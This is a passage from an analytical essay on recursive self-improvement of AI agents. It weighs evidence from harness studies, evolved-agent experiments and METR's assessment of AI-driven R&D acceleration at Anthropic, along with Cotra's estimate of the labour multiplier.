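Once a harness has the basics, further changes seem to matter less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses on seven models and reran every model. Each harness was best on some model, but no two differed when averaged over all seven models. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. The harnesses differed mostly in how many tokens they used. Other researchers have reported gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses, so the result may not hold for bare or badly built ones.

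*HELIX* (2026) produced 64 evolved harnesses. Only two beat the baseline harness, Pi, and 23 solved no tasks. The best solved 52 of 100 tasks, compared with Pi's 50. Together, the 64 harnesses and Pi solved 79 tasks, which the paper presents as added breadth. But 65 attempts with Pi alone would also have solved more than 50 tasks, so much of the extra breadth may be elicitation, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

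### Where the "self" ends

Someone who builds or buys agents can reasonably reply that the source of a gain doesn't matter. An agent that solves twice as many tasks is worth the same whether it, a stronger model or an engineer wrote the edits. Human inventors use instruments and ideas that other people made, and we still say they invented something. A group of models and people can also improve faster than before even if no single member improves itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

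In this wider loop, a helper can belong to the "self". OpenAI's o1 was an outside helper in the DGM run because nothing the DGM did could improve it. If a laboratory used its agents to build the next diagnoser, and that diagnoser then improved the agents, the help would grow as the agents improved, and some of a would become b. ABC News reports that labs already define recursive improvement differently, with some counting any feedback from AI into model development and others counting only fully autonomous improvement.

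The reply is right about usefulness but doesn't help with forecasts. The upgraded and compounding agents in the table are equally useful at round 80 but 16 points apart 40 rounds later. A forecaster needs to know which inputs grow when the system improves. If another company trains the editor's model, further progress depends on that company's next release. If a person writes the strategies, as Ganesan did for the Infinity Machine, progress is limited by how many good ones that person can think of. Drawing the boundary of the "self" means sorting the inputs this way.

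Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to and argues that each improvement loop depends on some automated signal that stands in for human judgement. A benchmark score is one such signal, so the people who choose the benchmark influence the loop's results even though they are outside it. He also thinks that a loop closed to outside input will break down. He argues that agents running on the same trained model tend to converge on the same ideas, and that improvement needs variety.

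The analogy is only partly convincing. The DGM run without an archive hardly improved, much as he would predict, but the agents in *SelfSearch* improved slightly without seeing any benchmark scores. Most other systems are not closed in his sense, because tests add new information every round and an archive preserves variety.

His stronger evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished NeurIPS submissions, without the papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for experiments, but they did not use feedback well and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. An editor would need to use feedback and recognize failure to choose what to improve, and o1 or a person often supplies those skills. The study covers only the models it tested, so it can't show what later ones will do.

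### Attribution for a whole laboratory

The source of a gain now matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI, not faster growth in computing power or some other input.

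In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR and that METR accepts no payment for such work, only access and tokens, though Salvaggio calls the report commissioned. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

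Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the team also wrote that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

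About the cause, METR was confident only that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and accounts for 40% of current progress. The same judgement would give 18% at a pace of 1.3 and 53% at a pace of 3. These figures also treat AI's help as simply adding to everyone else's work, when the two surely depend on each other.

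The public also can't check the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR saw that evidence, so its judgement deserves more weight than the public numbers alone would support.

The upgraded editor in the table produces such a doubling, with progress following one straight line and then a steeper one. Epoch AI found a similar change in the best score on its own index, which began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. AI wasn't doing much of the research then, and a change of method by people could explain the faster growth. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted three measures of progress best overall. Several curves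 that keep accelerating also fitted individual measures well, so it could not determine a growth rate.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, makes the best case that the acceleration will compound. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total while compute grows as before (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Assuming labour and experiments matter equally, she squares the factor, so AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the multiplier has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. She guesses the multiplier is now about 10.

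In the table's terms, a single upgrade would not keep a at 0.5 for long, and a doubled pace that lasts is some evidence that the help itself is growing. But the size of that help depends heavily on her assumption about the weights of labour and experiments. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, the multiplier would be about 3 to 5 if labour carried 70% of the weight, and 10 to 39 if it carried 30%.

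She notes that 10 is close to the average speed-up of 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. That figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa says METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of calibrating such answers. The amount of code is not a much better measure. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

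Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's assessment to suggest that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. For now, people choose most of the ideas to try, and AI helps them try more.

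Anthropic could get better evidence than a before-and-after comparison by having randomly chosen teams work for a few months with the previous year's model while the others use the newest one. This would be the company's equivalent of a fixed-editor ablation. Teams share code and ideas, so the comparison would probably understate the difference. Repeating it with each new model would also show whether the help is growing.
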